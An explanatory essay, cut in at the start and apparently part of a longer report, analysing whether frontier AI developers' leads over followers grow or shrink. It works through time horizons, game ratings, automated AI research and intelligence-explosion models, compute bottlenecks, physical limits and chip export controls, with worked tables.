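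To turn a horizon into a success rate, they assume that the 80% horizon is a fifth as long as the 50% horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found it to be between a sixth and a quarter as long, with nearly the same doubling time. These assumptions determine each developer's success rate at any task length and date. The table shows the results of their formulas, with gaps in percentage points.

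| Years after GPT-4 | Leader's 50% horizon | Follower's 50% horizon | Gap in success, one-hour tasks | Gap in success, four-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes | 22 | 13 |
| 4 | 11.4 hours | 1.3 hours | 33 | 43 |
| 8 | 1,325 hours | 18 hours | 7 | 21 |
| 12 | 154,000 hours | 248 hours | 1 | 3 |

Four years after GPT-4, the leader is about 10 hours ahead in task length and 33 percentage points ahead on one-hour tasks (89% against 56%). After eight years, its lead in task length has grown to about 1,300 hours, but its lead on one-hour tasks has shrunk to 7 points.

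The gap in success rates peaks later and higher on longer tasks. On one-hour tasks it peaks at 34 points after about three and a half years, and on four-hour tasks at 47 points after nearly five years. The follower therefore eventually catches up on any test of fixed length, but the gap opens again when a longer test replaces it. Someone who always judges models by the hardest work they can do would never see convergence, even though the follower catches up on every particular task.

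The follower's lag also grows with the required success rate. The leader reaches a 50% success rate on one-hour tasks after just under 2 years, and the follower after 3.5. Reaching 99% takes them 6.4 and 11.7 years. Users who can tolerate frequent failures therefore wait about a year and a half longer for the follower to catch up, and those who need near-certainty wait more than five years longer.

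Fogelson and colleagues stress that these figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter than seven months. If compute grew at the same rate, a shorter doubling time would make the gap in task length grow faster, and the gap on one-hour tasks would peak and close sooner. The extrapolation also stretches the idea of a time horizon. The 154,000 hours in the last row is about 77 years of full-time work, and nobody can measure how long a person takes to do a task that long.

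### Games, and contests where only rank counts

Games offer a cleaner test because players' strength has a precise definition. In the Bradley-Terry model, each player i has a strength γᵢ and beats player j with probability

γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

The Elo rating is the same measure of strength, γ, on a logarithmic scale. Neumann and Gros, in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), give the conversion as rating = 400 × log₁₀ γ. So if ratings rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, strength rises as a power of compute. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) recounts that researchers have found this pattern in Connect Four, Pentago and Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides.

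A win rate against a fixed opponent can't exceed 100%, so it converges. Fogelson and colleagues use chess as an example: the best engines keep improving, but a cheap smartphone can already defeat a world champion. For someone who only wants to beat humans, the leader's advantage no longer matters.

The outcome is different when the leader and the follower play each other. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 models on Hex and found that ten times the compute added about 500 rating points, and that a player with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two-thirds of the games. If two developers start level and one triples its spending relative to the other's every year, that slope implies it wins about 80% of games after one year and 98% after three. The win rate is still bounded, but it depends on both players' compute, and the theorem covers only measures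 that depend on one player's.

More compute can't improve on perfect play, so the follower eventually catches up on any given board. On boards up to 9 × 9, Jones trained models that played as well as a program known to be perfect. Training for the largest board took a little under three hours on one graphics card. But each increase in board size raised the compute needed for perfect play sevenfold. At the growth rates that Fogelson and colleagues use, the leader would master the next size about every 10 months and the fixed-budget developer every 17 or 18, so the gap between the largest boards they have mastered would keep growing.

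Some rewards depend only on rank. A government might give a whole contract to whichever model scores highest, or a trading firm might profit only if it reacts before its rivals. Pilz and colleagues also cite court cases and competition for audiences. The leader can take the entire reward however small its advantage becomes, so converging scores don't imply converging income. Fogelson and colleagues accept that their framework doesn't cover such contests directly.

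Chance weakens this advantage. In year 12 of the worked example, the leader almost never fails a one-hour task and the follower fails about 0.9% of them. If the buyer tests both on 100 tasks, the follower has about a 42% chance of a perfect score, so the two will often tie. A small lead reliably wins the whole prize only if the contest is accurate enough to detect it, or if the models compete directly, as in Hex, where the better one can exploit its rival's mistakes.

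### When better models stop being worth more

The argument for a lasting lead is about measured performance, which can keep rising after people have stopped caring about the gains. Pilz and colleagues distinguish a technical ceiling, where performance can't improve, from a practical one, where further improvement is no longer useful. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. A voice-controlled device with a fixed set of commands gains nothing from a model that understands rarer words. In such uses, followers catch up in every way that matters to customers.

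Fogelson and colleagues incorporate this objection by asking what users value. They compare two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the work every few hours and wants it to be correct each time. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project at a tolerable risk of failure. The first will eventually see little difference between an expensive model and a cheap one, while the second will keep paying for the best model.

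The number of users who resemble the second engineer depends partly on whether long projects can be split up. In year 8 of the example, the leader's model completes a 1,325-hour project half the time. The follower's model could do the same project as 73 pieces of about 18 hours each. If half of its attempts fail and it can retry, it will need about 146 attempts in total. That may be worthwhile if attempts are cheap and failures are easy to spot.

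Retrying may help less than this suggests. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that when models attempted one of METR's tasks repeatedly, all the attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. A model that fails a piece once is likely to fail it again. Splitting a long project also requires someone to plan the pieces and check that they fit together, which is part of what makes the project hard.

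Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model's value may keep rising as it becomes able to do longer tasks, because employers often pay people for their time. This is plausible for tasks that take days or weeks. It is much less convincing for tasks of 1,000 hours or more, because few people work that long without review and customers might reasonably prefer to see intermediate results.

Whether customers keep paying for further improvement affects the size of the gap as well as its importance. A leader can keep raising its spending exponentially only if its revenue grows fast enough to justify it. If customers stop paying for further improvement, the leader's budget grows more slowly, and the gap in compute may shrink. Fogelson and colleagues therefore regard AI companies' revenue as an especially important measure of capability. But a company can keep its customers after losing its technical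 lead, for example by building its model into software they already use, so high revenue isn't proof of a better model.

### Dangerous capabilities with a threshold

Some dangers depend on whether a model can do a particular thing at all. Fogelson and colleagues give the examples of reliably helping someone to reproduce a software vulnerability, automate a phishing campaign or assemble a dangerous biological protocol from scattered information. Once a model can do this, further improvement may add little harm. Such a capability behaves like a bounded measure, so if shared progress continues, the leader's growing advantage in task length won't stop developers on small fixed budgets from reaching it.

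The warning time depends on how demanding the threshold is. Suppose a danger begins when models can complete 40-hour tasks half the time. In the worked example, the leader reaches that point about 5 years after GPT-4 and the fixed-budget developer after about 9, which leaves about four years to prepare. Better-funded followers would reach it sooner, and if the leader released its model's parameters, others would have the capability immediately.

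Rules based on the size of a training run may miss developers who reach a capability later. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations as a threshold for systemic risk. If algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient every year, a capability that first required that much compute will require only a hundredth of it after four and a half years. *Small models, big threats* (2026) warns that better use of tools, longer computation when answering and compressed parameters are also moving capabilities from large systems to compact models that run on consumer devices. Some specialised models never needed much compute. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about 10²⁰ operations, a thousandth of what GPT-3 used. Pilz and colleagues note that similar tools might help develop biological weapons.

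Other dangers keep growing with capability. An attacker may care about how many targets it can reach, how fast it can exploit a weakness or whether it can adapt to an active defender. A low failure rate can also be misleading when the harm from each failure is growing. If each year a model misbehaves 20% less often but the harm from each incident doubles, the expected harm rises by 60% a year.

A lasting lead can help defenders in these cases. By the time weaker models can find a software flaw, the leader's model may already have found it and helped to repair it. Even close to a ceiling, a large developer can run many more copies of its model than a small attacker can. Pilz and colleagues caution that the benefit to defenders depends on the field. A very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker one helped to design, and defenders may need private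 networks or communications that they have no legal right to access.

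## The view that automated AI research widens the lead

In the arguments so far, algorithms improve at a rate that doesn't depend on who is ahead. That changes if AI systems do much of the research on their successors. The developer with the best models then also has the best automated researchers, so its lead helps it improve faster.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) dispute that certainty in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Machines could do all the research and still improve more and more slowly if each new idea is enough harder to find than the last.

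### When growth accelerates

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a given level of capability takes half as much training compute, and let R be research effort. In its usual form the model is

dA/dt = k × R^λ × A^(1−β)

where k is a constant. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

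g = k × R^λ / A^β

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas become harder to find. If β is positive, effort must rise with efficiency to keep growth steady, and the ratio r = λ/β determines by how much. Each time efficiency doubles, effort must also double if r = 1, but must rise by only 41% if r = 2.

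Now suppose that better algorithms produce better AI systems, which add to research effort. If a 1% gain in efficiency raises effort by φ%, then R is proportional to A^φ, and g is proportional to A^(λφ − β). Growth therefore accelerates, without any more people or chips, when

r × φ > 1

For example, if λ and β both equal 1, a fourfold gain in efficiency halves the growth rate when φ is 0.5, leaves it unchanged when φ is 1, and doubles it when φ is 1.5.

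Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought in 2025, called the accelerating case a "software intelligence explosion" and argued that it is plausible once AI systems can do all the research. If the AI systems' research capacity then rises in proportion to efficiency, φ is 1 and the outcome depends on whether r exceeds 1. Davidson and Houlden extend the argument in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* by estimating how much progress speeds up when research is fully automated, how much less productive AI researchers are when many work in parallel, and how far software is from its limits.

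Full automation isn't necessary if something else makes φ large enough. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises an Anthropic risk report for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before AI systems do all of it.

### The same six months, a growing ratio

The simplest accelerating case has a growth rate proportional to the level already reached, so that dA/dt = c × A². The solution is A = 1 / (c × (T − t)), which rises ever faster towards a date T at which the formula gives infinity. Suppose that capability follows this curve, and that a follower repeats the leader's history exactly six months later. When the leader has x years left before T, the follower has x + 0.5, so

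Ratio = (x + 0.5) / x = 1 + 0.5/x

In the table, the leader's level is 1 at one year before T.

| Time left before T | Leader's level | Follower's level | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 1.125 |
| 1 year | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 3 months | 4 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 3 |
| 1 month | 12 | 1.71 | 10.29 | 7 |

With exponential growth, a constant lag means a constant ratio. Here the follower's lag stays constant, but its level still falls to a seventh of the leader's. To keep the leader's level at 1.5 times its own, the follower would have to cut its lag to about six weeks by the time the leader is three months from T, and to two weeks a couple of months later.

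A late start is the mildest handicap a follower can have. A follower with fewer chips or researchers also moves along the curve more slowly. Suppose the two developers are at the same level four years before the leader's T, and from then on the follower improves half as fast as the leader did at each level. Three months before the leader's T, the leader's level is 8.5 times the follower's, and the follower's T comes four years after the leader's.

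The date T depends heavily on the strength of the feedback. If the growth rate rises as A^s, where s = λφ − β, then T is 1/(s × g) years away, where g is the current growth rate. For algorithms that now triple in efficiency every year, that is 11 months if s is 1 and about nine years if s is 0.1. A small error in any of the exponents can move the date by years, or remove it if s is negative.

Capability can't become infinite, so growth must slow before T, and a ceiling would let the follower catch up. If growth stopped at a level of 4, the leader would reach that level three months before T, when its level would be three times the follower's. The follower would get there six months later. The lead would last only if the leader used those six months to secure it.

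### Decisive advantage

Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. In *Superintelligence*, he argues that a project could gain one by reaching strong superintelligence only months before its rivals, because those months might be enough to stop them from ever catching up. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, makes a similar claim about states. It predicts that superintelligence will give its owner a military advantage perhaps comparable only with that of nuclear weapons, and treats every month of lead as valuable.

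The nuclear comparison also gives some reason to doubt that a lead would be decisive. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it didn't use them to take over the world or to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. An advantage is decisive only if its owner is willing to use it and can turn it into physical power in time. Building factories or weapons may take longer than six months, however good the designs are.

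A lead could also become permanent without any use of force. RAND, a research institute, describes a "decisive economic advantage", which arises when a leader's AI capabilities, deployment and reinvested proceeds reinforce one another, widening the gap to followers over time. This could happen without a sudden jump, but the leader would have to keep most of the proceeds, and customers who can switch to a cheaper rival would limit them.

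Cunningham and colleagues add a reason why an advantage in research might not carry over to other fields. Their model allows for "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, and "broad" ones, which matter for the wider economy. Improvements to an algorithm are easy to check automatically, so AI systems may get better quickly at finding them, and at much of mathematics and programming, but slowly at work where success is harder to verify. A leader could then be far ahead at training models efficiently and only a little ahead at running a company or designing a weapon. The advantage could still spread to other fields, since a narrow system might discover a method that lets models learn new skills from far fewer examples.

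### Experiments need compute

Automated AI researchers may propose a hundred times as many ideas, but testing them takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model.

How much this slows the feedback depends on how easily research labour can replace experimental compute. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ, the percentage by which the mix of two inputs shifts when their relative price changes by 1%. If labour L and experimental compute E initially count equally, a standard formula for research effort is

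R = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When AI multiplies labour by 100 and experimental compute stays the same, effort rises as follows.

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0 | none |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour would only double research effort. Whether there is an explosion at all could therefore depend on this elasticity, and nobody has a good estimate of it. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to infer it in 2025 from how AI companies responded to changes in relative prices, but Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Researchers can test a technique with little compute if results from small models carry over to large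 ones, but if they have to test it near full size, every experiment needs more compute as models grow.

The companies could collect better evidence fairly easily. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, using AI labour in place of people to save money. A still cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

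Training compute may be a bottleneck too. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found that most past efficiency gains came from methods that help large models more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where T is now training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further has no effect until the developer gets more chips. But they add that researchers may have found methods suited to large models because they expected compute to keep growing, and might find others if that growth stopped.

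Compute bottlenecks are a good argument against a sudden explosion, but they don't help followers much. If progress depends on how many experiments a developer can run, the one with the most chips still learns fastest. Revenue can also ease the bottleneck, because a company with better models earns more and can buy more chips for experiments and training. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening. In their fuller model, this economic loop and the research loop can together produce acceleration when neither would alone. The supply of chips and power separately limits how long this growth can continue.

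### The slowest step

Research consists of many tasks, and speeding up some of them only helps until the others take up most of the time. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives the limit. If AI makes a fraction f of the work k times as fast, the whole speeds up by

1 / (1 − f + f/k)

If automation makes 90% of the work ten times as fast, research as a whole becomes 5.3 times as fast. If that 90% took no time, research would be ten times as fast, because the remaining 10% would still take as long as before. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into this limit, because Claude generates so much code that human review has become the constraint.

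The same thing can happen to algorithms. Suppose that training requires two processes, each using half of the total compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Perfecting that process halves the total compute, and then there is nothing left to gain. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. Some components also have little room for improvement. If the code that runs calculations on a chip uses 50% of the chip's capacity, research can at most double its efficiency.

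Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples by taking the low-hanging ones. The agent's early results can look like the start of rapid progress, but they are weak evidence of whether it can reach the rest of the tree.

The reply is that the slowest step doesn't have to stay slow. AI systems may be able to do next year what only people can do this year, and each time that happens, the limit in Amdahl's formula rises. Automating 99% of the work instead of 90% raises the limit from tenfold to 100-fold. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), say that they don't find the evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. Their statement reflects uncertainty and doesn't give a probability for such an acceleration.

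### Whether followers get the same help

The feedback widens the lead only if the leader keeps its results to itself, at least for a while. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues from historical cases that a single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world even if progress is gradual and technology spreads through trade and theft. A leader can keep its own discoveries secret while it learns from whatever others publish or sell, so information flows mostly towards the leader.

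In the six-month example, leaks have to get faster as T approaches to keep the ratio at the same level. Three months before T, cutting the lag from six months to one reduces the ratio from 3 to 1.33. One month before T, a one-month lag gives a ratio of 2. Job changes and published papers spread ideas over months, which may be too slow near T. But someone who steals a model's parameters gets the leader's current level of capability at once, including its ability to do research.

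Followers can also pay to use the leader's models. If the leader sells its best model to everyone on the day it starts using it, rivals' research effort rises too, and the feedback favours the leader only through its larger budget. The advantage therefore depends on how long a company uses a model internally before selling it, and on whether the version it sells is as good at AI research. A company that believed the feedback argument would have a strong reason to delay or restrict sales, but doing so would reduce the revenue that pays for its chips.

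### How much research AI systems do now

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude performs. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, the company examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, and Anthropic describes this as work that Claude "leads". Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work in August was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that about 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform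 at any one time.

That is a very fast rise, though the company rated its own work. The index also measures how much of the work Claude does, while the growth equation depends on how much more research gets done. If Claude's 26% took no time and everything else went at the old pace, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The actual gain could be larger, because AI also speeds up work that people lead, or smaller, because people still have to supervise and check.

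OpenAI's figures show a similar rise in use. In a post on the company's September report, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 by late August. He guesses that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Spending is a better sign than a benchmark score that researchers find the agents useful. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that benchmarks may not reflect real automation and propose tracking, among other things, the share of research spending that goes to capital.

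Evidence on output is thinner. Cunningham and colleagues collect several measurements:

- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- When Anthropic compared research decisions by people with those of its models, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, against 50% for models released in 2025.
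- Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Technical workers in a METR survey put their own gains from AI at 1.4 to 2 times.

Lines of code are easy to produce in bulk, and METR has found that people's reports of their own productivity are unreliable. In *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, Marcus dismisses Anthropic's June evidence as faster coding under human control and says that general intelligence will require new ideas. The result on research decisions counts somewhat against him, because choosing what to try next involves more than coding. However, picking the better of two options is still far from having a new idea.

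METR also tested AI agents directly, on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times as fast, and each 1% gain took people roughly 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version from March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000, but they made only small contributions. The cost of the human work is very uncertain, but the test comes closer to measuring φ than any survey does, because it measures the improvement itself.

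Cunningham and colleagues combine such figures into a rough test of the acceleration condition. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which makes r equal to 1. Tripling effective compute adds about 7 points on the ECI. For growth to sustain itself, 7 more points would therefore have to triple research effort, an increase of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave programmers no clear benefit. Even if researchers have become four times as productive since then, that is an increase of only 9% per point. To meet the condition, they would have had to become roughly ten times as productive.

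The margin is uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithms improve and research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, counting every stage of training. If research effort still triples each year, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold only 7%. A fourfold productivity gain would pass that threshold, but a twofold gain, the top of METR's range, comes to 4.4% a point and would not. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower r and raise the threshold. But Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so an average since early 2025 would understate the current gain.

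Feedback too weak to sustain itself can still widen a gap. At 9% a point, r × φ is about 0.56. With training compute held constant, growth in people and chips then produces 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times as much long-run algorithmic progress as it would without the feedback. If neither developer learns from the other, each percentage point by which the leader's research inputs outgrow the follower's adds about 2.3 points to the gap between their rates of efficiency growth. The leader's advantage in efficiency therefore grows exponentially, but not explosively.

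Forecasters disagree, partly because they answer different questions. In a METR survey of August 2025, respondents estimated the chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert's estimate was 20%, and the median superforecaster's (someone with an excellent forecasting record) was 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Both forecasts could be right, since a system could build its successor without doing it faster than people did. Todd concludes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration.

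*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and that nearly all the evidence on automated research comes from what companies choose to release. None of these measurements compares Anthropic or OpenAI, which are both leaders, with a follower. If followers are automating their research just as quickly, perhaps with models bought from the leaders, the 26% would be evidence of faster progress for everyone rather than a widening lead.

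## What a physical limit does to the gap

In the views covered so far, compute keeps growing. But training runs that grow several-fold a year need ever more chips, electricity and data, and at some point one of these will run short. Some people expect a shortage to stall the leader while everyone else catches up, while others expect it to protect whoever already has the chips and electricity.

### Levelling or entrenchment

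The argument that a physical limit narrows the gap is that a shortage affects the largest developer first. The leader needs a data centre bigger than any yet built, a power supply to match and more text than anyone has collected. A developer working at a tenth of that scale needs none of these, so it can keep growing after the leader stops. If the leader is stuck at ten times the follower's compute, the follower draws level in 1.8 years if it multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year, as leaders have done, or in 3.3 years if it only doubles it. Better algorithms don't change this, because both developers use them.

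A physical limit could entrench the leader by raising the price of compute. Followers benefit from shared hardware progress through a falling price per operation, but in a shortage that price may rise. Suppose that renting an operation becomes 50% more expensive each year while algorithms improve 2.8-fold. The effective compute of a developer renting on a fixed budget then grows only 1.87-fold a year. A leader that owns its chips and power supply still gets the full 2.8-fold gain, so its advantage grows by 50% a year even if it adds no chips.

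Old chips also keep their value when new ones stop improving. A dollar now buys about 1.4 times as many operations each year, so a newcomer that waits five years gets 5.4 times as many operations per dollar as the leader did. If that progress stalls, a five-year-old data centre is as good as a new one, apart from wear. Fogelson and colleagues warn that where unbounded performance is valuable, owners of compute could dictate terms of use, restrict applications that would hurt them and charge high prices for access.

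In a shortage, the developers with the most chips might also keep their lead in finding new methods if the most valuable ones help large models most, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) offers further evidence. Josephson's team added known improvements to a small language model with 165 million parameters and estimated how much more compute it would need to reach the same loss without them. Three common techniques together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.5 even at that size. Multi-query attention, which reduces memory use and matters a great deal in large models, saved no training compute. Drawing on the literature, Josephson estimates that the transformer design gives a 10- to 50-fold gain, but only at large scale, and that methods that depend on scale in this way account for perhaps 99% of the total historical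 gain.

Tom Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer developers can afford runs at the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, Nvidia chips that cost far more than most independent researchers can pay. That is a good reply for academics and fixed-budget developers, but a much weaker one for a rival company with thousands of chips, which can run the same experiments.

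### Which growth rate stops

Both arguments can be correct, because they assume that different things stop growing. Let K be the leader's effective compute divided by the follower's. Shared progress multiplies both by the same factor each year, so it doesn't change K. If the follower's budget is fixed, only the leader's spending changes K.

If the leader's spending stops growing, K stays where it is. The follower reaches the leader's present level once shared progress has multiplied its own effective compute by K. This takes a time τ for which g^τ = K, so

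Lag = ln K / ln g

With K = 10 and shared growth of 3.9-fold a year, the lag is about 1.7 years. If shared growth then falls to 1.4-fold because only hardware keeps improving, the same tenfold ratio means a lag of 6.8 years. A limit on chips might instead end hardware progress while algorithms still improve 2.8-fold a year. The lag would then be 2.2 years, unless a shortage of chips for experiments also slowed algorithmic progress.

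The lag takes time to reach these values. With the growth factors that Gundlach and colleagues use, a leader that starts level with the follower is tenfold ahead after 1.8 years, when the follower is 0.9 years behind. If the leader's spending then stops growing, the lag still doubles over the next 1.7 years, because the follower grows 3.9-fold a year and needs longer to make the gains that the leader made at 14-fold a year. During that time, someone who looked only at the lag would think the leader was still pulling away.

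If shared progress stopped while the leader could still buy more compute, the gap would be permanent, even on measures with a maximum. This could happen if chips stopped getting cheaper and leaders kept all their new methods secret. A developer with a fixed budget would then stop improving while the leader continued. The theorem that bounded measures converge would not apply, because it requires the follower's effective compute to keep growing.

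The table shows the gap five years after a limit takes effect, for a starting K of 10. The bounded measure is loss, with the Chinchilla exponent of 0.155 and a follower that starts 0.50 above the floor. The logarithmic measure is an index that rises 7 points whenever effective compute triples, roughly as the ECI does. The power-law measure is the time horizon, with the exponent of 0.454 that Whitfill and colleagues estimated and a follower that starts at one hour. The initial gaps are 0.15 in loss, 15 index points and 1.8 hours.

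| What stops growing | Loss gap (bounded) | Index gap (logarithmic) | Time-horizon gap (power law) | Lag in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.13, shrinking to 0 | 55 points, growing | 1,114 hours, growing | Grows by half a year each year |
| Leader's spending | 0.05, shrinking to 0 | 15 points, constant | 41 hours, growing | 1.7 years |
| Leader's spending and algorithms | 0.12, shrinking to 0 | 15 points, constant | 4 hours, growing | 6.8 years |
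| Shared progress, but not the leader's spending | 0.37, growing to 0.50 | 55 points, growing | 50 hours, growing | Follower never arrives |
| Everything | 0.15, constant | 15 points, constant | 1.8 hours, constant | Follower never arrives |
| Leader's spending, while the follower raises its own to match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows the levelling view, which holds only if the follower's budget can grow. If the follower's budget is fixed, a halt in the leader's spending makes the gap smaller on every measure than it would be with no limit, but closes it only in loss. The index gap stays at 15 points, and the gap in task length still grows because shared progress multiplies both developers' unequal task lengths by the same factor.

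A halt in the leader's spending also changes which unbounded measures converge. While the leader's compute outgrows the follower's exponentially, a measure has to grow more slowly than log log C to converge. Once the ratio of their compute is fixed, a measure with a reasonably smooth curve only has to grow more slowly than log C. A score equal to the square root of log C would therefore converge after the halt but not before.

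If algorithmic progress stalls at the same time as the leader's spending, the gap in task length after five years is 4 hours instead of 41, because neither developer has advanced very far. But the loss gap is more than twice as wide, and the eventual lag is four times as long. A general slowdown can therefore narrow the difference in what models can do while making followers wait much longer for each new capability.

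### A halt after five years

In an appendix to their 2025 paper, Gundlach and colleagues test what happens if growth in the leader's investment slows or stops after five years, which they say could result from energy limits or a lack of training data. The loss gap hardly changes. They explain that the leader's returns are already diminishing steeply by then.

Under the loss formula, the leader spends $580,000 on training in year 5 and has a loss 0.110 above the floor. If its spending keeps growing, it reaches $336 million in year 10, and the leader is 0.088 ahead of the fixed-budget developer. If its spending stays at $580,000, the leader is 0.064 ahead. Spending 580 times as much therefore adds only 0.024 to the lead. Most of the fall in the leader's loss comes from shared progress, which brings it from 0.110 to 0.038 above the floor with no increase in spending.

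It is fair to say the gap "hardly changes" relative to the whole history, in which it peaks at 0.20, but a halt still makes the year-10 gap 27% smaller. The effect is large on other measures. With continued spending, the leader would have 336,000 times the follower's effective compute in year 10, compared with 580 times after a halt. The halt would also cut the gap on the index in the table from about 81 points to 41, and the leader's time horizon from about 320 times the follower's to 18 times.

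The appendix varies only the leader's investment and assumes that shared progress continues. If the same energy shortage also halted progress in hardware and algorithms in year 5, the loss gap would stay at 0.185 permanently, about twice what it would be in year 10 without any halt. The appendix is good evidence that the predicted convergence in loss doesn't depend on leaders continually increasing their spending, but it can't show that convergence would continue in a general shortage.

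### Export controls as a limit on one side

A government can also create a shortage for its rivals alone. For example, the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, which limits the compute available to Chinese developers but not to American ones.

The effect depends on whether the controls reduce the rival's compute once or keep reducing its growth. Suppose both sides' effective compute grows 14-fold a year. If controls cut the rival's to a tenth once, the rival falls ten months behind and stays there. If they instead leave algorithms as its only source of growth, its effective compute grows 2.8-fold a year. It then advances at 39% of the leader's speed and falls another 0.6 years behind every year.

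Even in that harsher case, the distance between the rival's loss and the floor halves about every 4.3 years. Fogelson and colleagues therefore expect controls only to delay a rival on bounded measures. Gundlach and colleagues doubt that restricting compute is enough to keep frontier capability from spreading, and suggest that governments may also need to consider data, algorithms and research breakthroughs.

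The same controls can maintain a lasting gap on unbounded measures. If both sides start with a one-hour time horizon and the leader's doubles every seven months, the leader reaches about 380 hours after five years and the restricted rival about 10. A government that worries about a fixed danger, such as help with a known type of weapon, should therefore expect controls only to delay it, but one that wants its own companies to have the most capable agents can expect a benefit that lasts as long as the controls hold and longer tasks remain valuable.

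Controls might also speed up the growth of the rival's own chip industry. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that keeping his company out of China gives Huawei a protected home market where it can build scale and improve its chips. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument against the controls. In this argument, less compute now leads to faster growth later, and its strength depends on how much faster. If controls cut the rival's compute to a tenth but make it grow 20% faster each year than it otherwise would, the rival needs about 12.6 years to recover the loss. If compute grows 50% faster, the rival needs about 5.7 years.

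### What restricted developers have managed

Josephson's example of a compute-restricted developer is China's DeepSeek. The final training run for its V3 model took 2.8 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on the more powerful H100. Josephson attributes DeepSeek's strong results to better algorithms, including lower-precision arithmetic and a design that uses only part of the model for each token.

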